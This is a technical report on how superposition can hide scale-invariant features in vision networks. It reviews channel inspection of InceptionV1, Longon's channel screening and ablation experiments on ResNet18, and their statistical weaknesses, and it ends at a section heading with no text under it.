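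A better readout could fix some errors, but not the one that occurs when B and C appear together. The sum is also wrong when B appears alone with strength 2, since 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. Taking the smaller of the two channels, which equals h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂), fixes that error because it gives 0 for B at any strength and 0.71 for A. But B and C together produce the activation (1, 1), which is exactly what A would produce at strength 1.41, so no readout of Post can distinguish the two cases.

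This matters more when the features are common. Suppose A, B and C are each present in an image with probability p, independently. The readout is positive whenever A is present. It is also positive, falsely, when A is absent but B and C are both present, which happens with probability (1 − p)p². If p is 0.5, a fifth of the positive readings are false. If p is 0.1, about 8% are false, and if p is 0.01, about 1%.

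Adding more features to the same channels makes the condition stricter. In the version with D and E, any two of the four other features produce a positive reading when they occur together. With p = 0.1, at least two of them occur in 5.2% of images, while B and C occur together in only 1%. The additional features make A harder to find with a channel test and harder for the network to use.

### A channel that passes for the wrong reason

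Shared channels can also produce the opposite error. Suppose a channel responds to small dots at In and to blurred edges at Pre. These unrelated features share the channel only because the layer has more features than channels. Each gives 1 for its preferred image. Enlarging the dot by interpolation softens its edge, which slightly excites the blurred-edge detector and raises Pre from 0 to 0.1.

This channel passes both checks in Longon's 2025 study. Post responds equally to the favourite images of In and Pre, and enlarging In's favourite image increases the response at Pre. But the channel is not scale-invariant. If In does not respond to large dots, Post responds with 1 to a small dot and 0.1 to a large one.

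The equality check cannot detect the problem because it measures only how strong the two responses are, not whether their causes are related. Longon likens a channel that passes the check to an OR gate, which is active when either input is. Such a channel represents a scale-invariant circle feature if its inputs are small circles and large circles, but it is polysemantic if they are dots and blurred edges.

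The enlarging check has to distinguish the two, and it is easy to pass by accident if any increase counts. Suppose Pre's responses before and after enlargement are unrelated numbers from one distribution that is symmetric around zero. The second response must be positive and larger than the first. It is positive half the time. In half of those cases the first response is negative and the channel passes, and in the other half both are positive and the channel passes half the time. The total is

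1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/8.

For normally distributed responses, the chance falls towards 1/4 as the two responses become more alike. This is a rough model of a trained network, and the equality check would remove some accidental passes, but a block with a hundred polysemantic channels could still easily produce a few.

Requiring a large increase would help. In the dot example, the enlarged image produces only 10% of Pre's maximum response, while a true large copy should produce much more. Longon calculated a score based on fractions like this, but used it to rank the channels that had passed, not to exclude any. The 2024 study calls its criteria "certainly insufficient" and predicts false positives. It suggests that the criteria might still be necessary. That could be true for a channel, but the example with A shows that it is not true for a layer.

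Measuring Post directly on one pattern at two sizes would expose the false positive, because the dot gives 1 at one size and 0.1 at the other. It would also show that channel 1 in the earlier example responds to A with 0.71 at both sizes. But someone would have to think of trying A, even though every visualization of the channel points to B. If 25 channels shared the feature, each would respond to A with only 0.2, and other features in the same image could easily outweigh that response.

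Because both errors are possible, the number of channels that pass can be higher or lower than the number of scale-invariant features in a layer.

### From possibility to frequency

The two-channel example proves that a layer can contain a scale-invariant feature that channel tests miss, but it doesn't show how often training produces one. That frequency depends on whether In and Pre use similar directions, how many features share each channel, and how often those features occur together.

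Experiments by Longon and colleagues give some indication of how training arranges features, although they compared separate networks rather than two points in one block. They trained pairs of small networks with 64 artificial features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons, each starting from different random weights. The networks in a pair shared many features but arranged them differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network whose mix of shared features correlated with its own above 0.5. Comparing neurons one by one can therefore miss shared features even when the arrangement is learned rather than constructed by hand. In and Pre may match better than these paired networks did, because they are trained jointly and the network adds them together.

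The evidence from a full-sized network is less direct. Longon and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet50, a deeper relative of ResNet18, and matched their neurons one to one. When they matched the learned features of sparse autoencoders instead, the match was worse in a second-stage layer and better in a fourth-stage layer. They suggest that the second-stage layer has simpler features with less superposition, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits there. They acknowledge that they cannot check how a real network arranges its features, and that the autoencoder might have created new representations instead of separating existing ones.

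If ResNet18 follows the same pattern, superposition would be strongest in its deepest blocks, where combining responses to a pattern at different sizes may be least useful. Receptive fields there cover almost the whole image, which, as Longon suggests, may restrict features to one scale. Hidden scale-invariant features would then be most plausible in layers deep enough for channels to carry several features each, but shallow enough for a pattern to appear at several sizes within the receptive field. No one has established that ResNet18 has such a layer.

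Finding a readout that works would also be inconclusive, because a readout could succeed in ResNet18 even if the classifier never used the feature. The readout for A in the example is an AND of two channels. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues showed that even suitable random networks with one hidden layer make the AND of every pair of inputs approximately readable.

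## Neuron-by-neuron inspection of InceptionV1

The first layer of a vision network usually contains many copies of one template, such as an edge filter at different angles and sizes. Researchers noticed this early because first-layer weights connect directly to pixels, so anyone can view them as small images. Around 2020, a group based mostly at OpenAI went through deeper layers of InceptionV1 one channel at a time and found the same kind of repetition. What they call a "neuron" is usually what this report calls a channel.

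In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues describe families of channels that detect rotated, resized, mirrored or recoloured versions of the same pattern. Rotated copies are most common in the early layers, and mirrored pairs become common in the middle ones. Some families vary in two ways, such as one whose channels detect a different hue on each side, like green and purple, and differ in both angle and hue. Moving the hues of one of these channels halfway round the colour wheel has the same effect as rotating the image by 180°.

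The best-studied family is a set of ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b. If the ten were evenly spaced in orientation, rotating an image by 36° would shift each channel's response to the next channel, and the ten responses together would satisfy f(gx) = g f(x). The real spacing is uneven, so the equation holds only approximately.

### Identifying a family

Inspecting a channel normally starts with a feature visualization. The optimiser begins with random noise and makes only changes that raise the channel's activation, so if the result is a curve, curves cause the channel to respond. The image shows little about what else might weakly excite the channel.

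Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) therefore also examined photographs in *Curve Detectors*. Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 for one channel, 379. The strongest responses came reliably from curves at the expected angle. Weak responses were far more common and had more varied causes. When the group weighted each response by its strength and frequency, complete and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They suspect the rest consists of labelling errors and noisy images.

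To test whether the ten channels detect the same thing at different angles, the researchers took photographs that excited one channel, rotated them, and recorded all ten responses. As one channel's response faded, its neighbour's rose. They repeated the test with drawn curves so they could vary the angle and the radius separately. Some simple drawings excited a channel to 24 standard deviations above its average.

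The tests with drawn curves also showed that each channel responds to curves with a wide range of radii, and even partly to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius. A curve detector is therefore selective for angle but fairly insensitive to size, so a test that works well for rotation may give a less clear result for scale. The choice of plot can also hide the effect of size. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies a similar test to vision transformers, a newer kind of network. It varies both the angle and the curvature of drawn curves but plots only the largest response at each angle, so readers cannot tell which curvature produced it.

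The weights provide a separate check. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen channels in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Each has its own preferred angle. The strongest weights into all of them come from the same two groups of channels in the preceding layer, conv2d2, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. The detectors differ in the spatial arrangement of these weights.

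The researchers summarised each group as a weighted combination of channels and used drawn textures to confirm that one combination responds to high frequencies and the other to low ones. The five largest weights in the fine-texture combination range from 0.93 to 0.55, so no single channel dominates it. In effect, the researchers had found a feature direction spread over several channels. They found it because they already had fifteen recognisable detectors in the next layer whose inputs they could trace back.

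For any transformation T, the pattern they were looking for is

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b)),

where W(a → b) is the set of weights from feature a to feature b. If T is a rotation by 90°, the weights from an upward-facing curve to a later upward-facing curve should match those from a right-facing curve to a later right-facing curve, after the grid of weights has turned by 90° as well.

### Circles built from larger and larger curves

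The main example for size is the circle. Olah and colleagues found that the same arrangement of weights turns curves into circles at different depths, and that the input curves are larger in the later layers.

A circle detector has positive weights from each curve channel where that curve would appear in a circle, such as at the top for an arch and on the right for a curve bulging to the right. If all the weights are equally strong, any half of a circle gives the same total. The circle detector is then invariant to rotation, although the curve channels that feed it are not. A related arrangement produces an "evolute" detector, which responds to curves that face away from the centre.

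| Layers | Input curves | Detector in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 → mixed3a | small | small circle |
| mixed3a → mixed3b | medium | medium evolute |
| mixed3b → mixed4a | large | large circle and large evolute |

This is the weight rule with T as an enlargement. Unlike a rotation, this T moves both features to a later layer. InceptionV1's design doesn't force the weights of one layer to resemble those of another, so the repetition must have come from training.

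In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues define a family as a set of features in a single layer. The circle detectors don't fit that definition because detectors for different sizes usually appear in different layers. When a circle doubles in size, the response moves from one layer to another, so f(gx) = g f(x) can hold only if f includes the activations of several layers. To form one size-invariant circle feature, a network would also have to carry the small-circle signal forward to the layer where the large-circle signal is computed. ResNet18's bypass can do this by addition, but InceptionV1 has no such bypass and would have to pass the signal through its weights.

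The circle evidence is also thinner than the curve evidence. The circuit in the table has detectors for two sizes of circle and two of evolute, though Olah and colleagues say they see circle detectors over a huge range of sizes. They report no experiment that resized a circle to see whether one detector takes over from another. Because the curve channels tolerate many radii, we can't tell from the weights alone which sizes a circle detector responds to. The small and large detectors might respond to ranges of sizes that barely overlap or overlap a great deal. Testing them on drawn circles of increasing radius would distinguish these cases without the soft edges of an enlarged photograph.

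Cammarata and colleagues compared curve detectors in four consecutive layers and found that the curves also change with depth. Some conv2d2 channels respond most to several nested curves of increasing radius, which may help later detectors tolerate different sizes. Curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in mixed3b do not. By mixed4a, many are better described as detectors of particular objects. Channel 406 looked like an upward-facing curve detector with odd secondary responses until photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans. The detectors in successive layers are therefore only roughly the same feature at a larger size.

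### Why weights are better evidence than pictures

Two channels may not detect the same feature at two sizes, even if their visualizations show a small circle and a large circle. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) give reasons to doubt inferences of this kind. They modified a layer of ResNet50 by adding a term to each channel that is zero for natural images but large for visualizations. All 512 channels then had nearly identical visualizations, but the network's accuracy on photographs did not change.

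Nobody suspects InceptionV1 of containing such a trick, but Geirhos and colleagues also tested unmodified networks and found that visualizations and natural images activate largely different paths. Two channels with similar visualizations might therefore respond differently to photographs.

Weights are harder to misread in this way because the network uses the same weights for every image. A match between weights is also less likely to be a coincidence. Olah and colleagues compare four early curve detectors with four later ones. Each of the 16 pairs has a 5 × 5 grid of weights, and the 400 weights follow one pattern. Each later detector receives positive weights from the early detector at the same angle and negative weights from the one at the opposite angle, and the grids rotate with the curves.

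An explanation based on weights can also be tested by its predictions. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using what they had learned from InceptionV1. Its curve detectors approximated the natural ones over a range of angles and radii. In another test, Olah and colleagues trained a network with half its channels forced to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, but it learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including curve, boundary and fur detectors. Both tests support the account of rotation, but neither tests the circle circuit across sizes.

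The evidence from weights is also incomplete. The grids for mixed3b combine two convolutions and ignore the ReLU between them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights into the curve detectors whose role they do not understand. One small weight may not matter, but a feature spread over 25 channels would reach the next layer mostly through small weights.

### Missing members

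Some families have what Olah and colleagues call "holes", where a transformed copy seems to be missing. Other families involve changes that, unlike rotations, do not form a group. For example, the researchers found detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head, and for human and dog versions of one feature. No simple operation on the pixels turns a dog into a human, so there is no g to put in the equation. The researchers still count these families as examples of equivariance, in a looser sense.

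The ten curve detectors in mixed3b also leave two large gaps in the range of angles and some smaller ones. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to "double curve detectors" in the same layer, which respond to curves at two different angles and help fill the gaps.

Suppose a double detector outputs 3 for a curve at either 90° or 200°, and no clean channel responds at 90°. Someone who lists only clean detectors would record a missing detector at 90°. The layer still responds to the curve, but the output of 3 alone does not identify its angle. If a clean channel responds at 200°, an output of 3 from the double detector with no response from the clean channel identifies a curve at 90°, so the missing detector is a combination of the two channels.

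This seems to have happened in InceptionV1, since *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later used sparse autoencoders to recover curve features at angles where no channel had responded.

The same uncertainty applies to size. If a layer has clean detectors for circles of radius 5 and 20 pixels but none for 10, the middle size may be absent, or it may be spread over several channels. It might also have a clean channel in another layer, where detectors for other circle sizes usually are. Inspecting the channels of one layer cannot distinguish these possibilities.

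### Channels with several meanings

Channels that respond to only one thing become harder to find deeper in the network. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report that channels responding to several unrelated things start to appear at layer mixed4d. One channel in the next layer, mixed4e, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argue that these share no subtle visual property, because the visualizations contain separate eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

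Such channels make weights harder to interpret. If a channel with five meanings connects to another channel with five meanings, one weight represents 25 possible connections. Inspectors can't tell which input feature a positive weight is for, and matching weights between two families are much weaker evidence of equivariance.

*Zoom In* also traces a feature from a clean channel into a group of mixed ones. Layer mixed4c has a channel that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, this car detector feeds a number of channels that seem to be mainly dog detectors, and no channel there detects cars as cleanly. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves channels and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

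Someone who started with mixed4d might well have labelled these channels dog detectors and concluded that the layer had no car feature. The researchers noticed the car feature because they could follow the weights forward from a clean car detector. A circle feature could be hidden in the same way, and following weights would reveal it only if a nearby layer still had a clean version. *Zoom In* gives no example of a hidden feature from a scale-equivariant family.

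### Counting families

Inspection can establish that a family exists when its members happen to line up with channels. It gives little guidance on how many families there are or how many members each has. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the curve detectors and argues that they all read from one continuous structure in the layer's activations. As a curve turns through 360°, the layer's activation vector traces a closed loop, and each channel responds to a short stretch of it. A single learned group of 16 directions stayed active at every angle.

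On this account, the count of ten includes only channels that respond cleanly to parts of the loop, and a hole is a stretch of the loop that none of them covers well. The method is designed to find groups of directions, so its success does not rule out a description in terms of separate features. Fel and colleagues studied orientation, but circle size also varies continuously, and the number of size detectors found could likewise depend on the method.

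The published examples are also unusually tidy. Olah and colleagues say they chose curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing to make the circuit easy to follow. They also say that other colour detectors have more complicated connections than the ones they show. They found the families by carefully looking through channels, which favours patterns that people easily recognise. Their impression is that the vast majority of early features are equivariant to rotation, hue, scale or some combination, but they don't count scale separately. Estimating how common scale-equivariant features are requires applying a fixed test to every channel, including the untidy ones, as Longon later tried to do in ResNet18.

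## Channel screening and ablation in ResNet18

Longon applied a fixed test to every channel in seven of ResNet18's eight blocks, first in the July 2024 study and then in a shorter paper presented in June 2025 at a workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference. In the 2025 paper, 77 of the 1,856 channels passed. Longon also removed the passing channels from two blocks, which hurt the classification of enlarged images slightly more than removing other channels did.

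Block labels give the stage and then the position within it, counting from zero, so block 2.1 is the second block of the second stage. Longon left out block 1.0 because its input comes from a pooling step that often gives the optimiser no gradient, which makes feature visualizations hard to produce.

### The two tests of 2025

For a channel c, let X_In be the image optimised to excite its centre neuron at In, and X_Pre the image optimised to excite the same neuron at Pre. Let S be the enlargement that stretches the central 112 × 112 pixels to 224 × 224. Longon's first test is

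ReLU(Pre_c(X_In)) < Pre_c(S(X_In)).

Enlarging the image that In prefers must increase the response at Pre, and the new response must be positive. Without the ReLU on the left, a change from −3 to −1 would pass, although Pre would still be lowering the channel's output. The second test is

2/3 < Post_c(X_In) / Post_c(X_Pre) < 3/2.

Post must respond about equally to the two images.

Suppose X_In produces 4.8 at In and 0.2 at Pre, giving 5 at Post, while X_Pre produces 0 at In and 4 at Pre, giving 4 at Post. The ratio of the Post values is 1.25, which is within the limits. If enlarging X_In raises Pre from 0.2 to 1.5, the channel passes both tests. Neither test measures Post's response to the enlarged image, which may still be weak, as with the dot-and-blurred-edge channel described earlier.

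Both tests rely on Longon's assumption that In holds the small copy of the pattern and Pre the large one. In's smaller receptive field (the area of the image that a neuron depends on) limits how large a pattern it can detect, but a neuron with a large receptive field can still detect small patterns. Pre could therefore hold the small copy and In the large one, if both fit within In's receptive field. Post would then be just as invariant, but the channel would probably fail the first test, because enlarging a pattern that is already large would take it further from the pattern Pre responds to most strongly.

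A channel can also fail the tests because it was already scale-invariant before the block. If In already responds to both sizes and Pre adds almost nothing, enlarging X_In will not raise Pre. The tests are designed to find only blocks that create scale invariance from two copies that differ in size by a factor of about two.

### The stricter tests of 2024

The ratio in the second test came from a broader question about how blocks change their input. In the 2024 study, Longon called this ratio the mix ratio and calculated it for every channel. A high ratio means the channel mostly passes its input feature through, a low ratio means the block overwrites that feature with its own, and a ratio near 1 means the output mixes the two. Overwriting dominated in the blocks that halve the grid and double the number of channels (2.0, 3.0 and 4.0). Ratios were spread more evenly in the other blocks, except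 for 4.1, where every channel had a ratio below 0.25.

The 2024 study had a third test, which reverses the first:

ReLU(In_c(X_Pre)) < In_c(S⁻¹(X_Pre)).

Here S⁻¹ shrinks the image to 112 × 112 pixels and fills the new border with mirrored parts of the picture. Longon acknowledges that this does not truly undo S. In deeper blocks, where the receptive field extends into the border, a neuron can respond to the mirrored fragments as well as to the shrunken pattern. The 2025 paper uses only the other two tests and doesn't explain why.

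Longon then ranked the passing channels by how much the two resizings raised their responses. The channels among the highest in their blocks included one for small and large black dots (channel 15 of block 2.0), one for rectilinear patterns (channel 108 of block 2.1), and two for oriented cylinders (channels 113 and 178 of block 3.1). Longon found the top channels of block 1.1 less obviously scale-invariant, and two of them also had relatively low scores.

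Longon repeated the 2024 tests with photographs because optimised images look nothing like them. Longon replaced each visualization with the nine ImageNet validation photographs that most excited the channel at the same point, and each response with the average over the nine. Twenty-three channels passed both versions, so their results are less likely to be peculiar to artificial images. But the photographs were still the channel's strongest stimuli, so the repeat, like the original tests, could miss a feature that excites the channel only weakly.

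### How many channels passed

The table compares the 2025 counts with the channels that passed both versions of the 2024 tests.

| Block | Channels | Passed in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Passed both versions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 1 |
| 2.0 | 128 | 2 | 1.6% | 4 |
| 2.1 | 128 | 23 | 18% | 9 |
| 3.0 | 256 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 3.1 | 256 | 46 | 18% | 9 |
| 4.0 | 512 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
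| 4.1 | 512 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Block 2.0 is odd because more channels passed the stricter 2024 tests than the looser 2025 ones. Channels 3, 7, 15 and 53 passed in 2024, but Longon lists only 50 and 53 in the supplement to the 2025 paper. Channels 3, 7 and 15 had already met both of the conditions that the later paper kept, so dropping the third condition cannot explain why they failed. The most likely cause is that the optimiser produced different visualizations the second time, and Longon warns that results may vary for this reason. The three channels that failed include the black-dot channel, which had been one of the best examples in its block.

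The visualisation settings also varied with depth. Optimisers often jitter the image, shifting it randomly at each step, to make the final picture easier to interpret. Longon found that strong jitter made the centre neuron's response to the finished image unreliable, so he used none in blocks 1.1 and 2.0, a little in block 3.0 and part of 2.1, and the usual amount in deeper blocks. Some of the variation between blocks could come from these settings.

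The zeros have more than one explanation. In block 4.1, no channel could have passed the ratio test in 2024, since every mix ratio was below 0.25. But even after Longon removed that test, only a few channels in 4.0 and 4.1 passed the other two. He thinks their large receptive fields may partly explain this. In block 3.0, an appreciable share of channels passed without the ratio test, though far fewer than in the neighbouring blocks, so the block may contain copies at two sizes that its outputs do not balance.

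Longon's count for the last blocks is zero, but the network could still be scale-invariant there. *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs* (Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier findings that intermediate layers contain information about scale and that networks become invariant to it only in the final layers. These findings are compatible with Longon's counts, because a late layer can inherit invariance from earlier blocks, or produce it by combining many channels, without adding a small and a large copy within one channel.

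For the channels that passed the 2025 screen, Longon also compared the nine photographs that excited them most at In, Pre and Post. The In and Pre sets did not overlap, while the Post set often contained some images from both, along with new ones. Longon says a channel that responds to one feature over a range of sizes should produce this pattern. The dot-and-blurred-edge channel would too, so the comparison cannot tell a scale-invariant channel from a polysemantic one.

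### The missing chance rate

To interpret the figure of 18%, we need to know how many channels would pass if In and Pre were unrelated. Neither paper reports this. One way to find out would be to apply the tests to mismatched channels. For example, we could enlarge the image that channel 17 prefers at In and measure the response of channel 80 at Pre, since the block never adds these two signals together. The ratio test could use ReLU(In₁₇ + Pre₈₀) as an artificial output. Block 2.1 has 128 × 127 = 16,256 mismatched pairs. If about 18% of them also passed, the 23 real channels would be no evidence that the block matches sizes within channels.

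In the simple model of unrelated responses discussed earlier, a channel passes the enlarging test by chance between a quarter and three eighths of the time. If a fifth of the 128 channels in block 2.1 also had a ratio within the limits, independently of the first test, then about 5% to 7.5% of them, or 6 to 10 channels, would pass both tests by chance. Longon found 23. For chance to explain all 23, between 48% and 72% of the channels would need a ratio within the limits.

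This model seems to overestimate how many channels pass by accident in the deepest blocks. If the enlarging and shrinking tests were independent, it would predict that 6% to 14% of channels pass both by accident, or 32 to 72 of the 512 channels in block 4.0 or 4.1, but Longon found only a few that passed. One possible reason is that responses in deep blocks are negative more often than the model assumes, which makes a positive response to an unrelated image less likely. But the rate of accidental passes could then be higher in the middle blocks, where most of the passing channels are, so each block needs its own control.

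An earlier measure of invariance corrects for this problem. *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) uses a score from Goodfellow and colleagues, in which a neuron "fires" when its response exceeds a threshold. The score is L divided by G, where L is the fraction of transformed copies of the neuron's most strongly activating images that make it fire, and G is the fraction of all images that do. Suppose two neurons each fire for 60% of the resized copies, but the first fires for 2% of all images and the second for 40%. Their scores are then 30 and 1.5. The second neuron seems robust to resizing only because it fires for so many images. Longon's test has no equivalent of G, so a channel that responds at Pre to many kinds of blurred image could pass because enlarging an image blurs it.

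### The ablation experiment

A channel can pass these tests without the classifier using it to recognise large and small objects. To look for a causal link, Longon removed the passing channels from block 2.1 or block 3.1, which had the highest shares of them, and measured the network's top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set.

Longon removed channels by mean ablation, replacing each channel's activations at every position with the average response of its centre neuron at Post over the validation images. The channel no longer varied from image to image, but the later layers still received a typical value, which disturbs them less than a zero would.

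Longon then enlarged every validation image by five different amounts, each measured as the percentage cropped from a width of 256 pixels. A 10% crop keeps the central 231 pixels and a 50% crop keeps the central 128. Longon resized each crop to the network's usual 224 pixels. At 50%, an object therefore takes up twice as much of the picture's width as in the full image. The experiment did not shrink any images, so it tests robustness only to enlargement.

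For comparison, each of ten trials removed randomly chosen channels that had failed the tests. The number removed matched the number that had passed, 23 in block 2.1 and 46 in block 3.1. Longon recognized that the passing channels might be more useful in general, for instance because more of them detected parts of dogs. In block 2.1, he therefore kept only random sets whose removal reduced accuracy on ordinary images by more than removing the passing set did. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so there he also accepted sets whose removal left accuracy up to 1% higher than removing the passing set did.

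For each amount of enlargement, Longon divided the accuracy without the passing channels by the accuracy without each control set, and averaged the ten ratios:

(1/10) Σᵢ (accuracy without passing channels) / (accuracy without control set i).

The baseline is the same calculation on images that had not been enlarged. In an invented example, if ordinary images give 60% without the passing channels and 59% without the controls, the baseline is 1.017. If enlarged images give 40% and 40.5%, the ratio falls to 0.988. The passing channels would then matter less than the controls for ordinary images but more for enlarged ones.

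In both blocks, the ratio was below the baseline at all five enlargements. Longon shows the ratios only in a plot and describes the effects as small but consistent across enlargements and random sets. He takes them as evidence that scale-invariant channels help the network recognise objects at different sizes, but allows that it may also use other mechanisms.

### Other explanations for the drop

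The accuracy ratio can fall even if the passing channels have no special relation to size. Suppose ablating the passing set leaves 60% accuracy on ordinary images and ablating the controls leaves 60.6%, a gap that the relaxed rule in block 3.1 allowed. The baseline ratio is then 60/60.6, or 0.990. If enlargement lowers both accuracies by 20 points, the gap is still 0.6 points, but the ratio falls to 40/40.6, or 0.985. Since the measured effects are small, part of the drop in block 3.1 could have arisen this way.

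This explanation does not work for block 2.1, where every control set did more damage on ordinary images, so the baseline ratio was above 1. If both accuracies fell by the same number of points, the ratio would rise, for example from 60/59 = 1.017 to 40/39 = 1.026. The measured ratio fell, so the result for block 2.1 is the more convincing of the two.

How the controls were selected raises a different problem in both blocks. Suppose ablating random sets of channels leaves an average accuracy of 63% on ordinary images, but ablating the selected sets leaves 60%. Some of this three-point deficit may arise because the selected channels happen to matter for objects at their ordinary size. On enlarged images, accuracy after ablating them would then move closer to the average for random sets. If the passing channels are more important as a group, as Longon feared, the damage from ablating them would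 not shrink in the same way, and the ratio would fall even if they had no particular role in handling size. This is more of a concern in block 3.1, where sufficiently damaging sets were hard to find and the controls were therefore more unusual.

One could avoid this selection by ablating many random sets of channels and plotting the network's accuracy on enlarged images against its accuracy on ordinary ones after each ablation. If the point for the channels that passed the screen fell clearly below the trend, ablating them would harm accuracy on enlarged images more than the accuracy on ordinary images predicts.

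The first test could also select channels that are useful for enlarged images without being scale-invariant. It requires Pre to respond more strongly to an enlarged picture, which favours channels that detect large, soft-edged patterns. Such patterns are more common in the enlarged validation images, so ablating Post would remove a useful detector and lower accuracy on those images even if the same channel detected something unrelated at In. Channels that pass the enlarging test but fail the ratio test would be a better control than random ones, because they should also tend to detect large patterns.

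The consistency of the results across ten trials and five enlargements is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Each block has only one passing set, which all ten trials compare with different controls. The error bars therefore show how much the controls vary, but not how much the result would change if new visualizations led to a different passing set. The five enlargements use the same photographs and differ only in the crop, so a set that happens to do badly at 30% will probably also do badly at 40%.

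### What the counts mean under superposition

The problems above would arise even if every channel carried exactly one feature. If features overlap, the 18% becomes harder to interpret, because it is a share of channels, not of features. One scale-invariant feature spread over 25 channels could dominate the visualizations of five of them and be counted five times, while a hidden one would not be counted. Even if each of the 23 passing channels in block 2.1 had its own scale-invariant feature, and no others were hidden, the share of features would be 9% if the block had 256 features and 4.5% if it had 512.

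Comparisons between blocks have the same problem, because a deeper block with fewer passing channels might have fewer scale-invariant features or the same number packed more tightly. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, which Longon co-wrote, analyse this problem for standard measures of how similar two networks are. If two networks store the same n features in m neurons each, using unrelated random directions, the measures give a similarity of roughly m/(m + n). For 512 features in 128 neurons, that is about 0.2, although the networks represent the same features. In simulations, two networks that shared only some features could score higher than two with identical features if the second pair compressed them more. Liu and colleagues did not analyse counts of passing channels, but these counts also depend on both which features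 a layer has and how it arranges them.

The ablation depends on the arrangement too. Let v be the direction of a feature, with length 1, and let A be the set of ablated channels. Mean ablation fixes the channels in A, so a readout along v keeps only the following fraction of the feature's variation:

1 − Σ_{c∈A} v_c².

If the feature lies along a single channel in the ablated set A, ablation removes it completely. If it is spread evenly over 25 of the 128 channels in block 2.1, each contributes 1/25 of the readout. A random set of 23 channels contains on average 25 × 23/128 ≈ 4.5 of these, so ablating it leaves about 82% of the readout.

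Ablating 23 channels slightly weakens almost every feature that is spread across many channels, including features unrelated to size. If a channel that passes the screen shows cylinders in its visualization but also carries fifty weaker features, we can't attribute the damage from removing it to cylinders alone. Longon selects controls by comparing the total damage on ordinary images, but ablating two different sets of channels can do the same total damage by weakening different features.

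The controls can also contain hidden scale-invariant features, which would make the measured effect too small. Suppose the scale-invariant features of block 2.1 add 6 percentage points to accuracy on enlarged images and nothing on ordinary ones. If they all lie along the passing channels, ablating those channels lowers accuracy on enlarged images by 6 points, while ablating the controls has no effect. Now suppose that half of the benefit comes from features spread evenly over all 128 channels, and that accuracy falls in proportion to the signal lost. Ablating any 23 channels then removes 18% of those 3 points, or about 0.5. Accuracy falls by 3.5 points when the passing channels are ablated and by 0.5 when the controls are, so the measured effect is 3 points, half of the features' real contribution.

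The difference would be even smaller if, unusually, the passing channels carried none of the hidden features and the other 105 carried them all. Removing 23 of those 105 would take away 22% of the hidden signal and cause a drop of about 0.7 points. Removing the passing set would cause a drop of 3 points, so the difference would be 2.3. In the extreme case, where every scale-invariant feature is hidden and spread evenly over the block, removing either set would do the same damage. The experiment would then show no difference, even if the network depended heavily on these features.

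Hidden features could explain Longon's small effect, but the effect would also be small if many of the passing channels were false positives, if other blocks could compensate for the loss, or if the classifier made little use of scale-invariant features. Choosing between these explanations would require an independent estimate of what the controls contain.

### Longon's proposals for further tests

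Longon suggests adapting the group crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on transformed copies of images, to look for hidden scale-equivariant features that the residual stream adds together. If this produced a feature direction v, an experimenter could ablate only the activation along v and leave the rest of each channel intact. Another feature whose direction overlapped with v by 0.09 would lose 0.09², or less than 1%, of its readout. By comparison, ablating 23 whole channels removes about 18% of a widely spread feature's readout.

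Other proposals concern the mechanism. Longon argues that if In and Pre hold two sizes of one feature, the weights that produce them should also match after a change of scale, as Olah and colleagues found for circles in InceptionV1. The weights of the dot-and-blurred-edge channel would probably not match, although polysemantic channels make weights harder to compare.

Longon suggests testing whether the residual stream contributes to scale invariance by training two networks from scratch, identical except that one has no residual stream, and comparing how well they recognise resized objects. Longon also points out that a network without a residual stream would need both sizes of a feature in the same layer before the next layer could combine them, so finding such pairs there would reveal a different route to invariance. Removing the residual stream could make the network harder to train,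 so a fair comparison would have to account for any difference in accuracy on ordinary images.

Longon is particularly interested in recurrent networks such as CORNet-S, which apply the same weights at successive time steps. The same feature detector could respond to different sizes at different steps, and a bypass could add the responses. This would reduce doubt about whether the two copies are the same feature, because the same weights would have computed both.

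In the visual systems of macaques and mice, some neurons send signals past the next processing area to a later one. Longon suggests that these bypass connections, which resemble the residual stream, may also help build scale invariance. If the bypass carries the small copy and the intermediate areas compute the large one, Longon predicts that scale-invariant neurons in the later area will respond sooner to small patterns than to large ones. If both signals went through the same intermediate areas, there would be no such reason to expect a difference.

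Longon's papers report no recordings that test this prediction. A test that recorded neurons one at a time would first have to select neurons that looked scale-invariant, and could miss any invariance spread across a population. It is unclear how much this matters in animals, because Longon and colleagues say it is uncertain whether brains use superposition.

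## Measurements on the whole layer

A feature that doesn't appear in any single channel can still appear in a measurement that uses all the channels together. The simplest such measurement fits a linear readout to a layer's activations. Andrearczyk and colleagues fitted one for object size in 2020, several years before Longon screened ResNet18. They wanted to know whether InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1, encodes size in individual channels or in combinations of them.

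### Reading object size from InceptionV3

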